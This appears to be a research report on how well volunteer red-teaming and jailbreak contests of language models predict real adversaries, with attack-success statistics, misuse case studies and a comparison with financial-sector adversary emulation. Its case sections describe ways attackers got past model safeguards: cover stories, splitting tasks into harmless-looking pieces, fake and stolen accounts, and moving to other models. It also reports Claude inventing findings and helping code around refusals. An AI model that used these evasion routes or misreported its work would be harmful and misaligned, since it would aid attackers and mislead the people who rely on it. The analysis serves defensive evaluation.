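Testing whether a model refuses forbidden requests is not enough to show how hard it is to misuse in general. A developer can truthfully report that volunteers rarely got its model to give a forbidden answer. But to claim that the model is hard to misuse for surveillance, the developer needs evidence from people who tried to build a surveillance system, or from its own investigations.

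### Harms that only volunteers look for

Volunteers also find failures that would not interest a criminal. If a chatbot insults people from a particular province, those people have good reason to care, but a fraudster has no reason to test for it unless the insults help with the fraud.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observations at three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They point out that "adversarial" sometimes refers to malicious attacks and sometimes to stress-testing, which can include checking for problems such as bias and unreliable answers. Much of the disagreement about volunteers comes from confusing the two meanings. A public event may imitate a criminal attack poorly but still be a good way to find out how a model treats the public.

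Some failures happen without an attacker. Singh and colleagues recall that in February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Many people attributed this to a hidden adjustment, meant to reduce bias, that added diversity terms to users' requests.

The 2024 Singapore exercise provides much stronger evidence. The organisers told 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to look for cultural bias in four models while writing as benign users would. In half a day, the experts submitted 2,209 replies. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of these as biased, or about 25 per expert. A later online round with 308 participants added 1,887 more.

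IMDA found that 86.1 percent of the accepted examples from the in-person event took only one exchange. The reward for single prompts probably raised this figure, but the examples show that ordinary users could encounter such bias without trying hard. Positively worded questions worked particularly well. For example, asking which province had the prettiest people could produce a stereotype as easily as asking which had the ugliest.

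Before the event, experts from each country guided the testers by choosing the kinds of bias that mattered most there. India's experts added caste to the list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. An organiser of the exercise said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that race may matter more in Singapore, and religion or geography elsewhere. Criminals' choice of targets would not show which biases matter most in each country.

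In the first section's notation, these findings have weight in *t*, the testers' mix of attacks, but almost none in *a*, the adversaries' mix, so they help little in estimating the real failure rate under attack. A developer who wants to know how a model will treat its customers needs a third set of weights, for ordinary use. The Singapore experts' mix was closer to ordinary use than a contest entrant's would be. But the experts were looking for bias, so their results don't show how often the average user would encounter it.

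Singh and colleagues argue that organisers of public tests should examine how a company builds its model and the conditions in which people use it, as well as the model's replies to prompts. Public events usually let people judge only a finished system. Someone who could question the plans for a companion app might notice that it had no way of making sure customers knew they were talking to a machine. Questioning plans in this way would bring public testing closer to the dating-app case than more prompts would.

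Some of the weaknesses that volunteers find while looking for everyday harms, such as weaker safeguards in languages other than English, could also help criminals. In the 2024 exercise, 69.4 percent of the accepted examples of bias were in regional languages. The testers' language skills influenced this share, so it doesn't prove that the models were more than twice as biased in those languages. The 2026 contest, which tested for leaks of protected information, provided similar evidence. According to IMDA, one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract protected data from an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer.

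## How much more persistent are real adversaries?

One participant in Singapore's 2026 contest needed 58 techniques to extract protected data in English, so persistence can determine whether an attacker finds a weakness at all. Volunteers' persistence is hard to compare with that of adversaries, partly because people persist in different ways.

An attacker can persist within a conversation, for example by rewording a refused request or approaching it gradually. Attackers can also make a fresh attempt, in a new conversation or with a new attack. Some come back after a provider has blocked their requests or banned their accounts. Contests mostly measure fresh attempts, and the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe allowed only those. Some volunteer exercises also have time limits, which restrict fresh attempts too.

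### The chance of succeeding at least once

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

About 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 1,000. Under that assumption, a model that blocks nearly every casual attacker offers very little protection against someone willing to try a thousand times.

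The formula describes an attacker who needs only one success, such as a thief after a single file. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this attacker with one who needs an attack to work every time. The chance of *k* successes in a row is *p*ᵏ. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attack that works half the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3 percent chance of succeeding all five times. Repetition would therefore help the thief far more than a fraudster whose automated scheme fails whenever the model refuses.

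### Testing the formula on the 2026 contest

Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 goals, excluding four goals from a trial round. An even spread would give each goal about 324 attempts. With a success rate of 0.5 percent, the formula predicts that entrants would break 1 − 0.995³²⁴ of the goals, which is about 80 percent, or roughly 30 of the 37. They broke only 13, or 35 percent.

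Chance would usually shift the predicted number by only two or three goals, so it can't explain a shortfall of 17. Newer models have superseded all those in the contest and may have quite different success rates, but the reasons the formula failed are still relevant.

The goals were probably not equally difficult. Suppose that 24 of them were impossible and the other 13 equally easy. The average success rate of 0.5 percent would then mean a rate of about 1.4 percent on the easy goals. After 324 attempts on each goal, entrants would probably have broken all 13 easy goals and none of the others, which matches the result.

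Uneven effort could also produce such a result, since entrants could choose which models and goals to attack. Suppose all 37 goals were equally difficult, but entrants made 11,000 of their 12,000 attempts on just ten of them. The other 27 would have received about 37 attempts each, and the formula would predict 14 or 15 broken goals. Effort would have to be very lopsided to explain the whole gap, so unequal difficulty probably accounts for much of it. We would need the number of attempts on each goal to separate the two effects.

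The two causes may also reinforce each other. Entrants have a reason to leave goals that look hopeless and return to ones where something has already worked. Returning adds successes without breaking any new goals.

The attempts also weren't independent, since a small group of entrants made most of them. If an idea can't work on a particular goal, further variations of it add almost nothing to the attacker's chances.

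### Why an average rate can't be extrapolated

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined the effect of repeating each of 159 harmful prompts many times. The results for each prompt followed the repeated-attempt formula. The average success across prompts rose more slowly because the easy prompts succeeded early, leaving the hard ones. One Llama 3 model was an exception because it had too few prompts with very low success rates to slow the average.

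*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for goals of unequal difficulty. It assumes that success rates vary between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts *n* on each goal,

share of goals broken ≈ 1 − *C* · *n*^(−α)

where *C* and α depend on how the success rates vary. A small α means that many goals are very hard, so extra attempts help slowly.

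Fitting this distribution to the figures for Opus 4.5 gives an α of about 0.19. The table compares that fit with two simpler assumptions. All three have an average success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt and assume equal effort on every goal.

| Attempts on each goal | Broken if all goals are equally hard | Broken if difficulty varies gradually | Broken if 24 of the 37 goals are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
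| 100 | 39% | 22% | 27% |
| 324 | 80% | 35% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 47% | 35% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 65% | 35% |

The last two columns both match the contest results, but they give different forecasts for a more determined attacker. With 10,000 attempts on each goal, the attacker would break about two thirds of the goals in one column and still only 35 percent in the other. A developer who knew only the average success rate and the number of broken goals couldn't tell which forecast to believe.

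An unbroken goal may also be less safe than it looks. If an attack on a goal had a true success rate of 0.9 percent, 324 independent attempts would still all fail about 5 percent of the time. With 24 unbroken goals, it would not be surprising if one or two had held only by chance.

In the contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. A thousand late attempts therefore produced about as many successes as a thousand early ones, and entrants showed no sign of running out of ways to attack. But this count includes repeated successes against the same goal, so the number of goals broken at least once could level off while successes kept rising.

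For three of the weaker models, successes started to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants had found attacks they could reuse. If the contest had ended after 4,000 attempts per model, a forecast based on its success rate would have been too low.

An attacker who already has good attacks needs less persistence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* includes a benchmark of successful attacks. With these attacks, one attempt per goal achieved 20 to 60 percent of the goals, depending on the model, and ten attempts per goal achieved nearly all of them for most models. Those models are old now, but the results show that attempt counts can be misleading if they ignore what the attacker knew at the start.

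### Persistence in the misuse reports

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is unusually easy to compare with a contest. An AI lab wanted to train its own model on Claude's hidden reasoning. It sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal the reasoning. Most failed, but some worked, and the lab used those in a larger campaign.

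That is about as many attempts as all the contest entrants made on Opus 4.5, but the lab had one goal instead of 37. Suppose each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of finding a particular weakness. An attacker who made 12,000 independent attempts would have about a 70 percent chance of finding it. With 324 attempts, roughly the contest's average per goal, the chance would be about 3 percent. Entrants in even a very large contest can therefore search each goal much less thoroughly than one determined organisation would.

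Other people persisted by changing what they asked for. An operator building an election manipulation platform for Malaysia responded to several refusals from Claude by negotiating milder wording, and kept working towards the same capability. In the Central African Republic, a propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist settled for a version based on anonymous sources. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss these later requests.

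The influenza case shows persistence over a much longer period. A researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. When the company retired one, the researcher moved to the other.

Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis, study design and ideas, and did not claim that they intended harm. Most of the thousands of messages were presumably ordinary steps in a long project, sent to models that would answer them, rather than attempts to get past a safeguard. Message counts in misuse reports often measure how much work someone did, while contests count attempts to break a rule, so dividing one by the other wouldn't tell us how much more persistent real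 adversaries are.

The chikungunya case is the clearest example of someone returning after a ban. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

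Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that the platform relied on. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

The operator also changed the platform so that it sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. A scientist using the platform who would have given up after one refusal could then still get an answer from another model.

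A contest tests none of this, because entrants who fail can try again and have no reason to practise getting back in. The ban on the platform's accounts did not end the activity, but it was probably still useful because it forced the operator to spend time and find new identities.

The Russian espionage group mentioned earlier used AI agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to refine the process. In the past, a new detection could force such a group to spend days or weeks on new tools. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted much of that burden back to the defenders.

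This group aimed its persistence mainly at its victims' defences and used Claude as one of its tools, so the case doesn't show that it made thousands of attempts to jailbreak Claude. But the case does show why a human tester's patience may be a poor guide to an adversary's, since a person gets tired or bored after a few hundred failures, while an automated process can continue for as long as someone pays for it.

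A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and none worked. The same person attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by repeating, with small changes, a method that had already worked once.

We can't infer from these cases how persistent adversaries usually are, because someone who gave up after two refusals would rarely have been notable enough for Anthropic to include. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse.

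### Giving up and switching

Contest entrants can fail thousands of times without penalty, and one more attempt may win a prize. The 50 most active entrants in the 2026 contest probably each made far more attempts than most people trying to get a model to write a phishing email would. But the other 414 entrants, who could also fail without penalty, averaged only about 79 attempts each.

The effect of giving up is easy to add to the formula. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker stops for good after a failed attempt. An attacker either succeeds at once, with probability *p*, or fails, carries on and is back in the same position as before. If *S* is the chance of eventually succeeding, then

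*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*, so *S* = *p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

With the same success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt, the results are:

| Chance of stopping after each failure | Chance of eventually succeeding |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 83% |

This calculation again treats all attempts as equally likely to succeed, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that a developer can gain as much by making attackers stop as by making each attack less likely to work. When *q* is much larger than *p*, either doubling *q* or halving *p* roughly halves the attacker's chance of success. A ban raises *q* if the person doesn't come back. Contests remove bans and most other reasons to stop, so their results can make a well-monitored service look weaker than it is against ordinary offenders.

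No published figures seem to show how soon refused or banned users give up. Anthropic reports that some people return, and OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan influence operation concerned repeat offending on OpenAI's own service. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues suggests that many offenders tried AI tools and found little use for them, but it doesn't include the number of refusals they met first. A provider could count how many users stop after one refusal, or after five, but it might mistake people who moved to a competitor or came back under a new name for people who gave up.

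Moving to a competitor seems to be common among the better-documented adversaries. Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. It eventually gave up because Fable's safeguards were spoiling the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

Fable's safeguards worked as Anthropic intended, but Zhipu continued its project elsewhere. How much such a switch protects the public depends on how capable the alternative models are. The influenza researcher ended up with models that Anthropic considers much less capable of helping, which is a gain for public safety. The chikungunya platform's customers may have lost little if the other companies' models were about as good.

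Most contests report results for each model separately, which helps developers improve their own products. But people who want harmful help can usually choose which model to use. In the prompt injection contest, entrants achieved 13 of the 37 goals on Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the goals had been requests for forbidden help, an attacker with access to both models could have avoided Opus 4.5's safeguards by using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

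Attackers have less of this freedom in prompt injection, because the victim chooses the model. An attacker who wants one particular company's data has to beat whatever agent that company uses, which may take a lot of persistence. But if any victim will do, the attacker can plant the same instructions in many places and wait for a weaker agent to read them. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside documents a day, so even a low success rate could matter. The number of attempts may make this attacker look persistent, even though they can give up on each victim after a single failure.

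## Which resources do real adversaries have that volunteers lack?

An attacker who sends thousands of attempts needs a steady supply of accounts, because an attentive provider will keep closing them. Contest entrants don't have this problem because they attack with permission. A typical volunteer probably works alone, on one model at a time. Published investigations describe adversaries with far larger budgets, though companies tend to publish their most striking cases.

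### Accounts by the thousand

Suppose a provider bans an account after 20 suspicious requests, and each request has a 0.5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. If the requests are independent, someone with one account has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding before the ban (1 − 0.995²⁰). Someone with 50 accounts can send 1,000 requests and has a 99 percent chance. For an attacker with many accounts, bans only slightly raise the cost of each attempt.

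The largest documented supplies come from distillation campaigns, which train one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic objects to rivals covertly distilling Claude, and attributes several such campaigns to Chinese AI labs. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period given.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
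|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 860 per account. When Anthropic banned one of the campaign's two main pools, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other.

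On an average day, Alibaba's accounts sent about six times as many requests as all the entrants in the 2026 prompt injection contest sent in three weeks. Alibaba was mostly repeating a method that already worked, not searching for weaknesses, since it attached the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. The searching happened in trials like the one described earlier, in which a lab sent over 12,000 requests to see which technique would succeed. At Alibaba's peak rate, a trial of that size would take about six minutes.

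The figures come from Anthropic, a commercial rival of the companies it accuses, and they have changed over time. Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That period overlaps with the one in the table, so either the campaign grew very quickly in the summer or Anthropic later found more of it.

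None of the accused companies appears to have replied publicly to the September report. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The expert they quote, Tian Feng, sees the accusation as an attempt to hold back China's technology. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude for distillation.

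China's commerce ministry has called similar allegations by US agencies groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, so this defence doesn't address the more specific charge that the labs used fake accounts.

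Large account networks can also hide who is using a model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One of them, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage to see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. A check on the Claude account would not have identified this user, because the account was under a false identity used by Moonshot.

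### Stolen keys and the extortion group

Other attackers steal their access. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, broke into companies and stole API keys, which are secret codes that let a program use a paid account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

According to Anthropic, someone who steals a key can sell it, run attacks at the owner's expense, or hide behind the owner's identity. Hiding is probably the hardest of these to reproduce in a volunteer test, because a provider that checks the account finds a real customer with an ordinary history. The French-speaking activist mentioned earlier ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the malicious requests with those of the keys' owners.

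Stolen access can also lead to more stolen access. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies had already used prompt injection against one vendor's automated testing system. This exposed the vendor's keys to several providers' models, and the criminal used those keys for further attacks. In a contest, the same injection would count as one success, and the tester would move on to the next scenario instead of using the keys.

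The extortion group shows how much a few people can do when AI agents do nearly all the work. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

Adversaries can also buy access. Google's May 2026 threat report describes attackers who try to use premium models anonymously through intermediary services, or automatically register accounts to exploit free trials. But buyers can't always trust the sellers. Anthropic describes a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details.

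The criminal mentioned earlier who claimed to have collected bug bounties from two extorted companies was one of these affiliates, and also appears to have gathered other people's bounty reports to help plan attacks on specific targets. Google found attackers experimenting with giving a model an archive of more than 85,000 weaknesses from a Chinese bug bounty platform to improve its search for new ones. Those reports concerned ordinary software, but a public collection of successful jailbreaks could be just as useful to an adversary.

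### Tools that connect the steps

The best-documented example of superior tools is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Guru and colleagues found that its 30 catalogued techniques were not an unusual number.

Most of the attackers' tools were free and widely available, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). They put their own work into software that connected the tools. One part of this software divided an attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate Claude agents. It also recorded what the agents found, chose the next tasks and tracked progress over several days, so a campaign could resume in a new session.

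Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the next step. An operator who needs ten minutes for every four hours of Claude's work could, in principle, supervise 24 such sequences at once, while a volunteer who has to type and read every message could supervise only one.

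The jailbreak was much less impressive than the software. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Many volunteers could have thought of this, and a test might well have shown that it worked. But a volunteer who used it to get help with one routine network scan would have had little evidence of harm to show a judge, since real security testers need the same help.

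Building such software has become easier. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, describes an attacker who assembled a system of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions. The system compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours and handled technical problems without an operator. Volunteers could probably build something similar, but a contest that allows only one action by one agent gives them no reason to.

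Not every attacker who wants such a system manages to build one. According to Riley, an espionage group with alleged links to China tried to design an automated attack system with Google's Gemini but did not succeed. Google had also not seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate, because people still approved the main stages of the 2025 campaign.

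### Expertise and the ability to check results

Volunteers may be better than many adversaries at jailbreaking. The disguises adversaries used in the investigations are often simple. For example, Google reports that one espionage group told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. Contest entrants who have spent weeks competing at such tricks would probably consider this a beginner's approach.

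Adversaries are more likely than volunteers to have expertise in the work that follows. In the Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates, for example, one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group kept lab copies of security products so its agents could test attacks on them. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new weaknesses in network equipment in one month, according to Anthropic.

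Attackers have to check what the model produces. During the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to validate every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

In a contest, a program or judge tells entrants whether an attack has worked, and they don't need to know whether the output would be useful outside the contest. A contest can therefore make expertise look less important than it is. A novice and an expert might both get a forbidden technical answer, but the expert is much more likely to notice that a crucial part of it is wrong.

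### Dividing work among several models

Many contests ask entrants to break a particular model, but real attackers can split a job among models, including downloadable ones with no working safeguards. A model that refuses every openly harmful request can still do the difficult parts that look harmless, and a weaker model can then do the easy part that is openly harmful.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports an early measurement of how much adversaries gain by combining models. In one experiment, the goal was to obtain working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced one, and a downloadable Llama 2 model succeeded at most 3.3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. Dividing the work into the same steps but giving them all to one model helped very little, so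 the gain came from combining the models.

The size of the gain depended on the weak model. Mistral 7B, another downloadable model, succeeded 24 percent of the time alone and 50 percent with Opus. GPT-4 judged the programs, and all these models are now very old. But Jones and colleagues' main point, that even a model that never produces a harmful output can help with misuse, doesn't depend on a particular model's weakness. They argue that red teams should therefore test combinations of models.

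Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested harder questions and newer models. They define the extra help an attacker gets as

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate with the weak model alone

The researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that met three conditions: weak models usually got them wrong, safety-trained models refused them, and strong models willing to answer them gave the same answer. Only 50 biology questions met all three. They then compared asking a strong model directly, using several established jailbreaks, and dividing the work between the strong model and a small downloadable one. Each attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question.

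| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Best jailbreak | Work divided with a weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Dividing the work generally gave the largest gains over asking directly with the models that refused most often. It was also far more effective than any of the jailbreaks for GPT-5, though a good jailbreak did about as well or better for most of the other models.

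The rise from 1.3 to 50.6 percent overstates what the attacker gained, because the questions were multiple-choice and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. If each question had four options, like those in the collection Brown and colleagues developed them from, an attacker who guessed would get about 25 percent right. The improvement over guessing would then be about 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of around 14 points because there were only 50 questions. Choosing the right answer is also much easier than carrying out a harmful project.

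Still, the results help interpret volunteer tests. The order of the models barely changed when the attacker divided the work, but the gap between GPT-5 and o3-mini shrank from 76 percentage points to 31. In this experiment, a test of direct requests would have ranked the models fairly well but greatly exaggerated the differences between them.

A volunteer test can also overstate the risk. If a volunteer gets a strong model to answer a question that a free, downloadable model would have answered, the attack counts as a success even though the uplift is close to zero. Brown and colleagues checked tasks from one widely used safety benchmark and found that weak models could already complete most of them.

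The supply of downloadable models without safeguards is growing, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research group 10a Labs. Other people repackage each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, so removing the original wouldn't necessarily remove the copies. Riley reports that a group with alleged links to China appears to have run downloadable models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This kept its requests away from the companies that might have noticed them.

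Investigators have also seen attackers divide work among commercial models. The dating-app studio used models from several providers for separate tasks. Anthropic says that Zhipu, in its campaign to copy hacking abilities, used another US company's leading model to solve security problems and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Each provider sees only its own part of the work unless the companies share what they find.

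### What attackers must work for

Contests give entrants things that even well-resourced attackers have to obtain for themselves, including knowledge of the target and a way to reach it. In the prompt injection contest, the organisers told entrants what the agent was doing and gave them a place to put the attack. Outside contests, Google describes someone who tried to identify the exact make and model of a victim's computer, and asked a model to look for photographs of the victim using it. A Russian espionage group broke into at least three companies that run hotel wi-fi to reach particular guests.

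Instant feedback gives volunteers less of an advantage over a well-equipped adversary. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a web page may never learn what the victim's agent did with it, but can practise on another copy of the same agent. The espionage groups that tested their work on lab copies of security products did much the same. Practice results are less reliable if the victim has added filters or uses different settings.

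Contest entrants can be as conspicuous as they like without risking a ban. Real attackers don't have this protection, which matters most when they can't easily replace an account. The espionage campaign's sustained activity led to its detection in mid-September 2025, and Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days as it found them.

A simple model shows how these advantages pull a contest's results in different directions. An attack causes harm only if it reaches the model, works, and produces something the attacker can use, so

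chance of harm = chance of reaching the model × chance of working × chance of using the result

Here each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers below are invented, and cover a whole campaign against one target.

| | Reaches the model | Works | Result is usable | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entrant | 100% | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lone attacker | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
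| Well-resourced group | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |

The contest's 40 percent is far too high as an estimate of the chance of harm from the lone attacker, because the contest removes the obstacles that stop most lone attackers. It is too low for the group, because the contest doesn't supply the resources that make a group dangerous.

Contests probably overstate how often an outsider's attack would work against an unfamiliar, monitored service, how many attempts someone with a single account could make, and how useful it is to get answers that are freely available elsewhere. They probably understate how many goals an organisation could achieve with thousands of accounts and several models, how much work it could automate, and how much more damage it could do after its first success.

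## How do security teams imitate known attackers, and does the method carry over?

In adversary emulation, security testers study the documented behaviour of a particular known attacker and then try to attack as it would. Contest entrants, by contrast, mostly choose their own methods. The aim of emulation is to bring *t*, the testers' mix of attacks, closer to *a*, the adversaries' mix. UK banks have gone through such tests for more than a decade, and their experience gives some idea of what the method could do for language models.

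### Scans, penetration tests and bug bounties

If the bakery chain wants to know how secure its computers are, the cheapest option is probably a vulnerability scan, in which a program checks each machine for known weaknesses such as outdated software. In a penetration test, a specialist goes further and tries to break into, say, the ordering website. In a bug bounty, outsiders are fairly free to choose where to look.

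An emulation starts with the attacker. The bakery might hear of a gang that steals from food companies by tricking helpdesks into resetting passwords and then altering suppliers' invoices. Testers would try the same sequence on the bakery and record whether anyone noticed the phone call, the unusual login or the new bank details. The bakery could do well in its scan and penetration test and still lose money this way, because the gang doesn't need a flaw in the website.

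The European Central Bank (ECB) has a scheme, TIBER-EU, for testing banks and other important financial firms by imitating known attackers. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), penetration tests give a detailed picture of technical weaknesses, often in a single system, but don't show how an organisation's people, processes and technology would cope with a complete attack.

### From intelligence to attack

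In a TIBER-EU test, an outside intelligence provider first spends about four to six weeks studying the firm and its likely attackers. The provider looks for anything an attacker could find, such as leaked passwords or employees' revealing posts on social media. It then proposes attack scenarios based on real groups, and the firm picks at least three.

Professional testers turn the scenarios into a detailed plan with agreed targets, called flags, and attack the firm's live systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the rules for compulsory tests modelled on TIBER-EU, requires at least 12 weeks of active attack.

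Almost nobody at the firm knows about the test except the small control team that manages it. The staff who defend the systems have to treat whatever they see as real. The European Commission reasons that staff who expected a test would be more alert than usual. The test is not graded pass or fail. Afterwards, the testers and defenders replay the attack together and compare what the testers did with what the defenders noticed.

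Testers who get stuck can ask the control team for a "leg-up", such as a login or information about the network. This lets them test the later defences even when the first one holds, but the results have to take the help into account. Suppose that testers get past the first defence unaided in two of ten attempts and receive a leg-up in the other eight. They then beat the second defence in five of the ten. An attacker's chance of beating both is about 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, even though half the attempts ended in success. (This assumes that the second defence works equally well against attackers who needed help and those who didn't.)

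The organisers of the 2026 prompt injection contest gave every entrant something like a leg-up by placing each attack where the agent would read it. The contest's success rates therefore measure only the second defence, the agent's resistance to an attack it has read.

### Who chooses the attacker?

The Bank of England and other UK regulators have used a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that one accredited provider describes the tested firm's likely attackers and writes the scenarios, and another carries out the attack. The EU rules allow one company to supply both services only if it keeps the two groups of staff adequately separated.

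The separation probably helps, because testers who chose the attacker themselves might pick one whose methods they already knew well. But it is incomplete, because testers in both schemes advise on whether a scenario is feasible. A likely attack may therefore be left out of the plan if it is hard to imitate safely or legally.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. The testers most often imitated state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment, but we can't calculate a success rate without the number of attempts.

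Many of the weaknesses the testers exploited were basic. Some firms had weak passwords, staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets, or helpdesks that hardly checked who was calling. This resembles the misuse cases in which capable groups got past a model's safeguards with a simple cover story. But testers with a deadline have their own reasons to choose easy methods, so the results don't prove that state hackers would have done the same.

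### MITRE's plans and evaluations

MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, publishes plans that any security team can use to imitate attackers. Its plan for APT3, a hacking group, draws on public reports of the group's behaviour. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of MITRE, distinguishes full plans, which follow one attacker from the first break-in to the theft of data, from micro plans, which cover a few techniques that many attackers share. Its *Adversary Emulation* library includes a full plan for Wizard Spider, a Russia-based criminal group known for malware that targets bank customers.

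The plans reproduce attackers' behaviour only in part. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* acknowledges that many public reports describe an attacker's malware and first break-in, but few describe how the attacker links one technique to the next. MITRE filled this gap from its own red-teaming experience, so someone who follows the APT3 plan is partly imitating MITRE's testers. MITRE also gave testers some freedom in how they reproduce each behaviour.

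MITRE also uses emulation to evaluate security products that monitor computers for signs of an attack. In a detection test, the attack runs to the end and MITRE records how much the product detected at each step. In a protection test, the product is allowed to block the attack. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the companies.

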